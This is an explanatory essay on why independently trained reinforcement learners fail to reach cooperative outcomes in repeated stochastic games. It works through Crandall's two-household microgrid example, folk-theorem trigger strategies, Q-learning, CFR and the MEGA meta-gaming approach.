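# Why independent learners fail to reach collaborative outcomes in repeated games with scarce shared resources

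## Repeated games, shared resources and learners that train separately

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The simplest such program is an independent learner, which updates its behaviour from its own experience and reward and treats the other learners as part of the environment. When independent learners repeatedly share a scarce resource, they often settle into a pattern of play that leaves all of them worse off than another pattern available to them.

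In *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, Crandall (2015) simulated two households that share a small power supply with a battery, day after day. One household has a valuable job to run before dawn, the other has one for the last hour of the day, and either job needs nearly everything the supply can deliver. Both jobs get done every day if each household leaves its lesser appliances off when the other's big job is coming up. Crandall let two copies of the same learning algorithm play the households, and tried this with two well-known algorithms. The households did not end up running their valuable jobs with either algorithm, although an arrangement existed that would have benefited both.

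### Stages, rounds and histories

The power supply is an example of a repeated stochastic game, which is a game of several stages that the players restart each round. A stage is the current physical situation. At each stage, every player picks an action without seeing what the others pick, and these actions together form the joint action. The joint action determines each player's immediate reward and, sometimes partly by chance, the next stage. Joint action **a** in stage s gives player i the reward r_i(s, **a**) and moves the game to stage s′ with probability P(s, **a**, s′). When play reaches a final stage, the round ends and everyone returns to the start. For the power supply, a round is a day, and a stage consists of the hour, the charge in the battery and the jobs that the players could run in that hour.

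Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, use a slightly different version, in which the round continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise ends. This γ acts as a discount factor, because a reward one step away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, given that the round may end first.

The stage does not include the history, which is what the players did earlier. Every day on the power supply begins from the same start stage, no matter who grabbed the power the evening before. A household that wants to refuse today because of yesterday's grab has to remember the history, so Crandall defines the full state, which a strategy may depend on, as the pair of stage and history.

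Letting players condition their actions on the history of play greatly increases the number of possible strategies. In a game with two players, one stage and two actions each, a player that looks only at the stage has two strategies that never randomize. If it also looks at the previous joint action, there are four possible histories and hence 2⁴ = 16 such strategies. Two previous rounds give 16 histories and 65,536 strategies, and three give about 18 billion billion. The numbers are far larger in games with thousands of stages, so designers often discard the history. Crandall did so for both algorithms on the power supply.

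### Training apart

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines independent learning as each player running an ordinary single-player algorithm on its own observations and rewards. Its appeal is mostly practical, since existing code works unchanged and nobody has to evaluate joint actions. With ten actions each, N players have 10^N joint actions, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*. The main alternative is to let a central process pool the players' information during training. This helps when one designer owns all the players, but it doesn't help two households or firms that each bought their software separately.

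Most experiments use self-play, meaning that every player runs the same learning algorithm. Some authors use the term only when the players also share one set of learned values, so that each plays against an exact copy of itself. This difference can change the result. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a study of the narrower kind, in which two players share a single table of values and provably learn to cooperate under certain conditions. Because they share the table, both players learn the same things and neither can start exploiting the other's habits, as players with separate tables can.

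### Who acts when, and what stops anyone taking more

A collaborative outcome is a pattern of play that gives every player a higher payoff than the outcome the learners settle on, usually through mutual restraint or turn-taking. Reaching one involves two tasks that are easily confused. The players have to coordinate on one of the many ways to divide up a day. Each player also needs a reason to keep to its part, because a household that has already run its job before dawn, for example, gains nothing that day by leaving the evening's power to its neighbour.

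*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) separates team problems, in which all players receive a common reward, from mixed-motive problems, in which each player has its own. Players in a team can't gain from each other's losses, but they can still fail to find the right joint action, so coordination can be the only obstacle.

The prisoner's dilemma isolates the other task. It has one stage, in which two players each choose "cooperate" or "defect". In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

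| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated. A player's security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do, is 1 here because a defector never gets less.

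Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, trace the difficulty to two motives, greed (exploiting a cooperator yields 4 rather than 3) and fear (cooperating with a defector yields 0 rather than 1). The stag hunt involves only fear, since a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator but may be let down. Chicken involves only greed, since exploiting a cooperator is tempting but meeting defection with defection gives the worst result. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, which probably explains why it is so used so widely in the literature. With these payoffs, its players also gain nothing by taking turns, because alternating between exploiting and being exploited averages 2 each, less than the 3 they get by cooperating throughout. The power supply is harder in this respect, because its players must agree on a schedule as well as resist temptation.

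### What patient players can sustain

If the two players meet only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Repetition changes this because a player can respond in later rounds to what the other did in earlier ones.

The general result is the folk theorem. In the version by Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, sufficiently patient players in an infinitely repeated game can sustain as an equilibrium any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its security level. A combination is feasible if some pattern of play, possibly a rotation among several joint actions, produces it. Munoz de Cote and Littman state the counterpart for repeated stochastic games in which players care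 about their average payoff per round.

The proof uses trigger strategies. Each player follows its part of the chosen pattern until somebody deviates, after which the others hold the deviator to its security level. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two players who cooperate under this threat earn 3 each per round. A player who defects earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, gaining 1 now but losing 2 in each round after that. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the losses add up to 2γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above one third. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the dilemma, the threshold is one half, and below it the only equilibrium is defection in every period.

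Besides patience, cooperation requires that the game have no fixed, known end. In a known last round, each player does better by defecting, so cooperating in the round before brings no later reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Strategies must also be able to depend on history, because a player that cannot react to a deviation cannot threaten to punish it. Endless punishment hurts the punisher too, so the threat may not be credible. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin address this with punishments of limited length, designed so that each player does better by carrying them out than by shirking.

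This shows that good equilibria exist, but bad ones do too. Two players who defect in every round, regardless of history, are in equilibrium however patient they are. Patient players can also be in equilibrium when they alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which one exploits the other, provided each threatens to punish any departure from the pattern. The exploited player then averages 1.5 to the other's 3.5, which is still above its security level of 1. Crandall (2005) observes in *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* that there are infinitely many equilibria whenever some outcome gives both players more than their security levels. The folk theorem doesn't predict which of them a pair of learners will reach. Fatima and colleagues add that if the players expect different equilibria, their actual play may not be an equilibrium at all.

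For two players who know the game, Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm efficiently computes a good equilibrium to any desired accuracy, so computation is not the obstacle in that case. The algorithm targets the payoffs that maximize the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels, and adds threats where needed. But it needs a full description of the game, including the other player's payoffs, and the plan works only if the other player goes along with it. An independent learner typically has only its own rewards to learn from and no agreement with any other player.

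### Four ways to learn

The cases that matter most for this question involve a handful of algorithms. Q-learning is the commonest. The learner keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, its current estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each move it revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

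Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the state it has moved to, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the table's highest value for any action b in that state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old estimate. Both are between 0 and 1. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally tries a random one because it can't learn about actions it never takes.

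Suppose a Q-learner plays the prisoner's dilemma without memory, so that there is only one state, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Its table entry for cooperating is 20, which is higher than its entry for defecting, so it cooperates. If the partner also cooperates, the learner receives 3 and the entry becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 20) = 20.1. If the partner defects, the learner receives 0 and the entry becomes 19.8. The table doesn't record the partner's choice, which affects only whether the entry rises or falls.

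The designer gives such a learner memory by changing what counts as a state, while keeping the update rule the same. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) define the state as the joint action of the previous round, so each player has a separate table with four states and eight entries.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it learns the value of actions directly from rewards. A model-based learner first estimates how the world and the other player behave, then plans with that estimate. The version in Crandall's power-supply experiments already knows the rules of the game and only has to estimate the other player. It counts how often the other player has taken each action in each stage and treats those frequencies as probabilities. It then computes, for each of its own actions, the expected sum of the immediate reward and the value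 of the next stage. With enough exploration, it learns a best response to a partner whose behaviour depends only on the stage and never changes. But because it estimates a single set of probabilities for each stage, it cannot represent a partner who holds back tomorrow because the learner held back today.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the behaviour itself. The policy π_θ(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and θ stands for adjustable numbers, usually the weights of a neural network. If J(θ) is the expected return, its slope is

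∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ],

where Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking a in s under the current policy and E averages over the states and actions that this policy brings about. The learner moves θ a small step along this slope, over and over, and actions that lead to higher returns become more probable. Two learners that do this independently each climb their own slope, and each one's step reshapes the slope under the other.

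Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, has been most successful in poker. It lowers regret separately at each decision point of a sequential game. For every action available there, the algorithm keeps a running tally of how much more that action would have earned than the mixture actually played, weighted by how likely the other players' moves and chance were to lead to that point. In the standard form, it then picks actions in proportion to their positive tallies. The algorithm takes the other players' moves as given when it computes the tallies, so they do not account for how a partner might react to different behaviour.

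### A moving target

A single Q-learner's table provably converges to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks neither too quickly nor too slowly (α = 1/t at step t works). The environment must also be stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each reward and each next state.

Other learners break that last requirement. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to a player that always chooses rock, but the rock player is learning too, and once it switches, paper may be the wrong choice even though the rules have not changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that a player's expected return can shift even while its own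 policy stays fixed, because the others have updated theirs. The problem is worst when the players train separately, with no information about one another's policies.

Meylahn and Schäfer treat each player as facing a stationary problem at any instant, defined by the game and the other player's current strategy, and almost always with a single best response. When the other player updates its strategy, the problem changes, sometimes drastically in the prisoner's dilemma with memory. The best response to a partner that always defects is to defect, but a patient player should cooperate with a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

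Independent learners can still succeed even though the convergence proof no longer applies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that they perform well in some cooperative and competitive settings. Crandall's 2005 dissertation describes an experiment by Sandholm and Crites in which Q-learners that could observe each other's actions sometimes learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but often learned to defect.

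Non-stationarity does not explain every failure either. In the prisoner's dilemma without memory, if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + 3p. Both values change as the partner learns and p changes, but defecting always earns 1 more, so even a learner that tracked these changes perfectly would defect.

Some methods do make each learner's environment more stable. One of them, "win or learn fast", makes a player learn slowly when it is doing well and quickly when it is doing badly. Maisonhaute and colleagues report that it settles at the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, while the plain version of the same algorithm does not. But one-shot rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium. In a repeated dilemma, stability alone helps much less, because two players who defect in every round also give each other a stationary environment.

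## Two players sharing an electricity supply

Crandall calls the game of the two households and their battery the Microgrid Scenario. *Non-Myopic Learning in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Crandall, 2014) lists every task in the game, so a reader can follow the conflict hour by hour.

### The rules of a day

A generator feeds the shared supply at the start of every hour, in amounts that vary over the day. A battery stores up to five units of unused electricity and loses its charge at midnight. Each player has ten tasks and can run each one once a day, in a single hour within that task's time window. Running a task uses a fixed amount of electricity and earns a fixed utility.

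| Player 1's task | Hours | Load | Utility | Player 2's task | Hours | Load | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 11 | 0–2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5–7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | **12** | 4–5 | 5.0 | **22.2** |
| 3 | 8–11 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 13 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 14 | 9–12 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 11–12 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 15 | 11–14 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 14–16 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 16 | 13–16 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
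| 7 | 17 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 17 | 15–17 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 18–20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 18 | 17 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 18–22 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 19 | 18–21 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| **10** | 23 | 5.0 | **20.2** | 20 | 22 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

The tasks on each player's list are worth 42 units of utility and use 29 units of electricity in total. About half of each player's utility comes from one task, which is Task 10 for player 1 and Task 12 for player 2. A day's generation isn't enough to power all twenty tasks.

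If the players try to use more electricity in an hour than is available, the supply blacks out. The battery empties, and the tasks they tried to run in that hour remain undone. To restart the supply, the players who tried to run something lose a total of two units of utility, split equally.

The game has 2,033 possible stages. At each stage, a player can run any combination of its open tasks (those it could still run in that hour), or none. In hour 11, for example, each player can have two open tasks, so each has four possible actions and the pair has sixteen joint actions.

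Both players know these rules and both sets of payoffs before the first day, so ignorance of how the supply works can't explain any failure. They can observe each other's actions, but neither knows how the other will behave or how many days they will play.

### A favour in the morning and a favour in the evening

Task 12 can run only if player 1 has not run Task 1 before hour 6, though player 1 can still run it in hour 6 or 7. In the evening, player 1 depends on player 2 instead, because Task 10 can run in hour 23 only if player 2 leaves Task 20 off in hour 22.

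Player 2 gives up much more than player 1 for these favours. Task 20 has a window of one hour, so player 2 loses it for the day, giving up 5.7 so that its neighbour gains 20.2, while player 1 only has to wait. Crandall computed the best joint schedules for several weightings of the two players' payoffs, and every one of them runs Task 12 in hour 5 and Task 1 in hour 6 or 7. In the schedule that most favours player 1, player 1 completes all ten of its tasks for the full 42.0, even though Task 12 also runs. Player 2 also has to skip its Task 11 for its own sake. None of the schedules includes this task, which would use 1.5 units in the first hours of the day for a utility of only 2.0.

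The evening matters far more for how the two players divide the gains. When the weighting strongly favours player 2, the best schedule runs Task 20 and gives player 1 a payoff of 11.3 and player 2 a payoff of 40.0. With a little more weight on player 1, the best schedule runs Task 10 instead, and the payoffs become 36.8 and 32.7. Player 2 loses 7.3 by giving up Task 20 and the much smaller Task 18, while player 1 gains 25.5.

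### Reasoning backwards from midnight

Suppose the players meet for only one day. In hour 23, only player 1 has a task left, and it will run Task 10 if there is enough electricity. In hour 22, player 2 decides whether to run Task 20. It has no later tasks, so it earns nothing by saving electricity and 5.7 by running Task 20. Player 1 can interfere only by running Task 9, whose window includes hour 22. If the supply cannot carry both tasks at once, this causes a blackout that blocks Task 20. Otherwise, player 2 earns the 5.7 and Task 10 fails.

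Player 1 can foresee in the morning that player 2 will want to run Task 20 whether or not player 1 has delayed Task 1, so waiting will not lead player 2 to reciprocate.

It's less clear why player 1 would refuse to wait, since it can wait without losing anything. Crandall doesn't explain this, and plots the generation over the day without listing the hourly amounts. The schedules show that a shortage of electricity doesn't force player 1 to run Task 1 early. Several run Task 1 in hour 6, right after Task 12 has used its five units, and player 2 has no task in that hour that could interfere.

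One possible reason is that blocking Task 12 leaves electricity in the battery that player 1 can use later in the morning. The more balanced schedules all leave out player 1's Task 3, so electricity is probably short then. Another possibility is that player 1 is indifferent. If Task 1 earns the same reward in hour 3 as in hour 6, a learner that looks only at its own reward has no reason to prefer the hour that suits its neighbour.

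A second day changes player 2's incentives, because if player 2 runs Task 20 in the evening, player 1 can respond by running Task 1 early the next morning. Player 2 would then lose 22.2, nearly four times the 5.7 it gained from Task 20. If player 2 values tomorrow's utility at δ times today's, it does better by not running Task 20 when 22.2δ is greater than 5.7, or when δ is above about 0.26. Player 1 gives up none of Task 1's utility by responding this way, since the task earns 7.0 at any hour of its window. So the good arrangement doesn't require unusually patient players, but player 1 has to react to what happened the evening before, and player 2 has to expect that reaction.

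### What the learners earned

Crandall had various algorithms play the game against copies of themselves for 365 days and averaged the results over 25 trials. One of the algorithms was FolkEgal, a planner by Munoz de Cote and Littman that computes a fair solution in advance and enforces it with threats.

| Both players use | Average utility per player per day |
|---|---|
| FolkEgal | 34.75 |
| A fixed strategy that maximizes the other player's payoff | 33.60 |
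| CFR | 17.55 |
| The model-based learner | 16.95 |
| A fixed strategy that guarantees the security level | 16.76 |

FolkEgal's 34.75 is the average of 36.8 and 32.7, the two players' payoffs when both valuable tasks run. The two learning algorithms earned about half as much, barely more than players earn when each guards against the worst the other could do. If Tasks 10 and 12 had both run every day, those tasks alone would have earned each player 21.2 on average. The learners earned well below that, so the two tasks cannot both have run every day unless blackouts offset much of the earnings. The averages do not show which task failed more often.

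In Crandall's 2015 paper on the same game, with 500 rounds, the gap is similar: 17.6 for CFR and 33.3 for FolkEgal.

More time to learn probably would not have helped CFR. Crandall also tested a version of CFR that computes an equilibrium of the one-day game before play begins and never changes it, and two copies of that version also earned 17.55. CFR therefore seems to have solved the one-day game correctly, but several of the joint schedules would give both players more than that solution does.

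### Planning without yesterday or tomorrow

The model-based learner's calculation shows where the good arrangement gets lost. At stage s, the learner values each of its own actions a as

Q(s, a) = Σ_b f(b | s) [ r(s, a, b) + Σ_s′ P(s, a, b, s′) V(s′) ],

where f(b | s) is the share of past visits to s in which the other player took action b, V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next stage, and r and P are the reward and the transition probability as before. The day ends after hour 23, so V is zero from then on.

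If player 2 has enough electricity for Task 20 in hour 22, running the task is worth 5.7 in that hour and 0 in hour 23, when player 2 has no tasks. Leaving it off is worth 0 in both hours. Running the task is therefore better for player 2 whatever it believes about its neighbour, unless it expects a blackout.

The calculation leaves out two things. The first is what happened the day before. Suppose player 2 has run Task 20 on 60 evenings out of 100, and player 1 has run Task 1 in hour 3 on the morning after each of those evenings and waited on the other 40 mornings. Player 1 is punishing player 2 consistently, but the learner pools all the mornings and estimates that player 1 runs Task 1 in hour 3 with probability 0.6. It then uses that estimate whether or not player 2 ran Task 20 the evening before.

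The learner also doesn't plan beyond the current day. If it could tell the two kinds of morning apart but still planned only until midnight, it would still compare 5.7 with 0. If it planned further ahead but treated both kinds of morning as the same, it would expect the same value W from the next day whatever it did, and would compare 5.7 + W with 0 + W. Neither change helps without the other. CFR, as Crandall ran it, has the same two limitations because it compares actions stage by stage within a single day.

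Crandall says that the two algorithms cannot effectively represent the compromise, but this needs a qualification. A strategy that looks only at the stage can carry out the good schedule, in which Player 2 leaves Task 20 off every evening. The two players in the table who maximize each other's payoffs do something of this kind, and they average 33.60 without any threat. But such a strategy cannot include the condition "as long as you did your part yesterday", and without it a player that maximizes its own payoff has no reason to hold back.

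The same limitation appears in a much smaller game. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents who each make one decision. Agent A can give up 0.1 to give agent B a benefit of 1. Chance then picks one of two states, with equal odds whatever A did, and B decides whether to give A a benefit of 9, at no loss to itself. If B can see only the state, it cannot make its gift depend on A's, so A never gives, and B gets 5 in every equilibrium without randomization. If B can also see what A did, there is an equilibrium in which both give, with payoffs of 8.9 for A and 6 for B. Giving nothing is still an equilibrium for both agents, so memory makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A single round is enough here because B loses nothing by giving. Player 2 loses 5.7 by doing its favour, so cooperation on the microgrid also requires the players to take the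 next day into account.

Sometimes players can coordinate using only the current stage, without remembering earlier ones. Munoz de Cote and Littman tested a planner that picks an equilibrium separately for each arrangement of two players on a small grid. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, the planner earned 46.5 per player, against 88.8 for FolkEgal. On another grid, where neither player could reach its goal unless the other stepped aside, the planner found a compromise worth 68.2 and 70.1, against FolkEgal's 78.7 each. In this compromise, player A stands in player B's goal and lets B walk past into a corner. B stays there until A has moved back to its starting square, and then both head for their goals and arrive together. A can leave safely because B is far from the goal, and neither player needs memory because their positions are part of the stage.

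The microgrid offers much less of this. By hour 22, the window for Task 12 has long been closed, so the stage contains no direct record of whether player 1 waited that morning. The reset at midnight then erases any trace of the evening.

### Why leave the history out

Crandall discarded the history because the number of strategies grows so fast. With two actions per stage, a player has 2^(stages × histories) strategies that never randomize, where "histories" is the number of histories the player can tell apart. Even with no memory, 2,033 stages allow 2^2,033 such strategies, a number with 612 digits. Each additional history adds 2,033 to the exponent, and a player with a full record of the previous day could distinguish a huge number of histories.

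Designers also have a good precedent for using policies that depend only on the current state. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) notes that this restriction loses nothing when there is a single decision maker, or when two players have exactly opposed interests. Standard reinforcement learning was developed on single-player problems, and two-player poker is a game of opposed interests. In general games with several players, the restriction can make outcomes much worse. *Value-Set Iteration* adds that the best policies under this restriction are also intractable to compute, and that allowing policies to depend on history removes both problems if the algorithm can compactly represent the exponentially growing number of histories.

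Still, the number of strategies overstates how much computation memory requires, because none of these learners goes through the strategies one by one. A table-based learner fills in one entry for each combination of stage, history and action, so its work grows with the number of stages times the number of histories, while the number of strategies is 2 to that power. The history can also be short. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, a learner needs to track only k states to best respond to a partner whose strategy switches among k internal states.

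On the microgrid, adding one bit to record whether both players kept to the schedule yesterday would double the number of stages to 4,066, which is quite manageable. Choosing what the bit should record is harder, because a player can check whether the schedule was kept only if it already has a schedule, and there are many possible ones. An independent learner that starts without one would have to learn both a schedule and which piece of history to record at the same time, within a few hundred days.

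### Is missing memory the cause?

The model-based learner and CFR could not sustain the good arrangement by threats because they lacked a history of past play. The microgrid experiment doesn't show whether they would have reached it with a memory, because FolkEgal differs from them in several ways at once: it plans for both players using both sets of payoffs, remembers deviations, and punishes them. Any of these could account for part of the gap between 17.55 and 34.75. Crandall also writes that Q-learning cannot learn effective strategies in this game within a reasonable number of days, because there are too many stages and joint actions, but reports no results for an ordinary Q-learner on it.

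In the same experiment, the model-based learner also played FolkEgal, which does punish. The learner averaged 21.87 and FolkEgal 13.59, so the threat of punishment was not enough to bring a learner without memory to the good schedule.

Two studies of a different repeated stochastic game come closer to testing memory directly. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players cross a maze from opposite corners. Only one of them can go through the nearest gate, so heading for it counts as defecting and choosing another gate counts as cooperating. In the version in *Just Add Pepper* (Crandall, 2012), each player gets 2 points per round for mutual defection and 5 for mutual cooperation, while a lone defector gets 7 and the other player gets 1.

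After 200,000 rounds of self-play, Q-learners without memory averaged about 2.2, not much better than mutual defection. Players using fictitious play, which predicts the other's actions much as the model-based learner does, averaged 2.0. An algorithm called M-Qubed, which remembers the last joint action at each stage, averaged 5.0. Memory may explain much of this higher average, but M-Qubed also starts with the most optimistic estimates possible, which leads it to explore, and falls back on its security strategy once its losses pass a set limit.

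A much simpler "satisficing" algorithm in the same study also averaged 5.0, and got there faster, without remembering any joint actions. It keeps an aspiration level for each stage, which starts high and moves gradually towards the payoffs it receives. It repeats its last action when the payoff meets that level and otherwise picks one at random. Two such players tend to stay dissatisfied until they happen to cooperate, and then they stop searching. The aspiration level does reflect the past, but only through the learner's own payoffs, with no record of who did what. So two learners can learn to cooperate without being able to reward or punish each other, if they aren't trying to maximize their payoffs. However, other learners can take advantage of them. Against a "win or learn fast" learner, the satisficing player averaged 1.64, less than it would get from mutual defection.

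Memory also has to cover the right events. Crandall paired the learners with tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that repeats its partner's choice from the previous round. Steady cooperation would have earned 5 points a round, but none of the learning algorithms cooperated consistently, and even M-Qubed averaged 3.86. Crandall argues that they failed because tit-for-tat responds to the gate its partner used in the last round as a whole, while the learners worked out their behaviour separately at each stage. M-Qubed remembered what the players did the last time they stood in the same positions, rather than who had defected.

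Crandall, Altakrori and Hassan (2011), in *Learning by Demonstration in Repeated Stochastic Games*, gave a learner both things missing on the microgrid. They used the same maze but counted the moves each player needed, so lower numbers are better. Each player needs 16 moves if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector needs 10 and the other player needs 32. Their model-free learner estimated an action's value by averaging the results that had followed it in similar situations. Its description of the situation included the gates both players had used in the previous round, and the results it averaged covered the rest of the current round and all of the next.

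That is just enough foresight to make cooperation worthwhile against a partner that answers defection with defection. Cooperating in two successive rounds takes 16 + 16 = 32 moves, while defecting in both takes 10 + 25 = 35. When the learner played the program SPaM, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection, it did learn to cooperate. SPaM requires the partner's payoffs and has a built-in definition of cooperation, so it isn't an independent learner in the usual sense.

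However, two copies of the learner with memory settled on mutual defection. The most likely explanation is that neither copy starts out punishing defection. At first, each copy's choice of gate depends little on what the other did in the previous round, and against such a partner, defecting is the better choice whatever the memory contains. Both therefore learn to defect before either has seen cooperation rewarded. Getting lost in the maze doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had removed moves that were unlikely to bring a player closer to a gate or its goal.

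## Learning to choose among a few complete strategies

The two copies of the maze learner with memory probably ended up defecting because neither punished defection at the start. Crandall proposed a remedy in the 2015 paper on the microgrid and called it MEGA, from "meta-gaming". The learner begins with a handful of complete strategies, some of which already punish defection, and only has to find out which one earns the highest reward with its partner.

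At the start of each round, the learner picks one strategy from its list and follows it until the round ends. It then looks at the payoff and picks again. This turns the game into a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. MEGA's list has at most thirteen strategies, whereas a microgrid player that looks only at the stage has 2^2,033 possible strategies.

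### Building the list

MEGA first works out which compromises the game allows. It treats the two players as a single decision maker who controls both players' actions and earns a weighted sum of their rewards:

y^ω(s, **a**) = ω r₁(s, **a**) + (1 − ω) r₂(s, **a**)

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much player 1's reward counts. The value of joint action **a** in stage s is then

Q^ω(s, **a**) = y^ω(s, **a**) + Σ_s′ P(s, **a**, s′) V^ω(s′),

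where V^ω(s′) is the highest value of any joint action in the next stage. This resembles the model-based learner's calculation, but the maximum is over joint actions, so neither player has to be predicted. Each weight yields a complete joint schedule that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other schedule gives one player more without giving the other less.

On the microgrid, ω = 0.1 yields the schedule that runs player 2's Task 20, with payoffs of (11.3, 40.0), and ω = 0.3 yields the one that runs player 1's Task 10, with payoffs of (36.8, 32.7). The second schedule has the higher weighted sum once ω exceeds about 0.22. The players can also alternate between the two schedules daily, for average payoffs of (24.05, 36.35). Their combined payoff is then lower than when Task 10 runs every day, but each player gets more than it would under its worse schedule. MEGA considers alternating between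 two schedules but excludes longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to recognize.

MEGA then picks up to five of these solutions as targets. One is the egalitarian solution, which is also FolkEgal's target. Two more each give one player as much as possible while the other still gets its security level. MEGA chooses the last two so that their payoffs lie as far as possible from those already picked. More targets would allow finer compromises, but the learner would take longer to try them all.

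Each target becomes a "leader" strategy, which plays its part of the target and punishes a partner who doesn't. The leader starts punishing only if a deviation has reduced its expected total for the current round and that total is now below a running average of its past totals. Suppose the target is (36.8, 32.7) and player 2 runs Task 20. Player 1 loses the 20.2 from Task 10 and ends the day with 16.6, which meets both conditions unless its recent days have been even worse. Player 1 then plays whatever holds player 2's payoff down the most, and continues on later days until player 2 has lost more than it gained by deviating. Player 2 loses far more than that gain in a single morning without Task 12, so the punishment can be short.

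Leaders do badly against a partner who never responds. In their maze experiments, Crandall and colleagues paired SPaM, the program that rewards cooperation and punishes defection, with a program that chose between two gates at random. SPaM kept trying to teach it to cooperate, while an ordinary learner defected and did better. So MEGA's list also includes followers. For each target, one follower plays its part of the target unconditionally, in case the partner is a leader. Another is the model-based learner from the microgrid, and a third plays the security strategy.

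The last strategy, called Bouncer, is for partners who cannot connect a punishment with their earlier actions. A player using it tries to keep the two players' payoffs as close as possible, so that the partner doesn't benefit from taking more than its share in the first place.

Crandall shows that this short list preserves three properties of the full game. The player can still guarantee itself its security level, the list eventually contains a best response to any partner whose behaviour depends only on the stage and never changes, and the leaders correspond to equilibria of the repeated game. The leaders already have the memory and foresight that CFR and the model-based learner lacked, so the learner choosing among them doesn't have to discover either.

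### A good plan that never changes

One of the leaders is FolkEgal, the planner that earned about twice as much as the learning algorithms on the microgrid when each played a copy of itself. Munoz de Cote and Littman find its target with a kind of binary search. The search starts from two schedules, the best one for player 1 and the best one for player 2. Usually each favours its own player too much, so the algorithm finds the weight ω at which both schedules give the same weighted sum of the players' payoffs, and solves the game for that weight. If the new schedule has a higher sum, it replaces the earlier schedule that favours the same player. Each step at least halves the area in which a better compromise could still lie, so the search is short. The players then alternate between the last two schedules in the proportions that equalize their gains.

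The result can be better than a human designer would think of. In their grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Munoz de Cote and Littman expected both players to walk to their private goals at the sides, with the shared goal in the centre serving as a threat. FolkEgal instead produced a strategy in which one player takes the short walk to the shared goal and waits beside it until the other reaches its private goal. This saves a few steps, and the players swap roles from round to round.

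FolkEgal computes all of this before the first round and never revises it, even if its partner is aiming for a different compromise or can't learn from punishment. When Crandall matched it with the five weakest algorithms in a microgrid tournament, it averaged 12.8, while CFR averaged 20.1 against the same partners. MEGA is meant to keep FolkEgal's plan available without having to follow it.

### Two more games

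Crandall tested MEGA on the microgrid and on two other games. *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015) gives the full rules of both. The first is the maze prisoner's dilemma with different scoring. A player loses one point per move and earns 30 for reaching its goal. If only one player heads for gate A, the nearest gate, that player scores 22 and the other scores 0. If both try gate A at once, it closes and they score 7 each. If both choose gate B, they score 16 each, which is more than the 11 they would each average by taking turns at gate A.

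The second is the Block Game, in which taking turns is the best arrangement. Two players share nine numbered blocks in three shapes and three colours, and pick alternately until each has three. A player scores the sum of its numbers if its blocks all have the same shape, all have the same colour, or differ from one another in both. Otherwise, it loses a quarter of the sum. The squares total 40 and the triangles 10.

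Either player can guarantee itself 18 points by collecting blocks that all differ, and both get 18 in the equilibrium of a single round. But they average 25 each per round if one takes all the squares for 40 points, the other takes all the triangles for 10, and they swap in the next round. This requires some trust, because the player taking the triangles could get 18 that round instead. If it does and its partner then stops cooperating, though, it gets 18 in the next round instead of 40.

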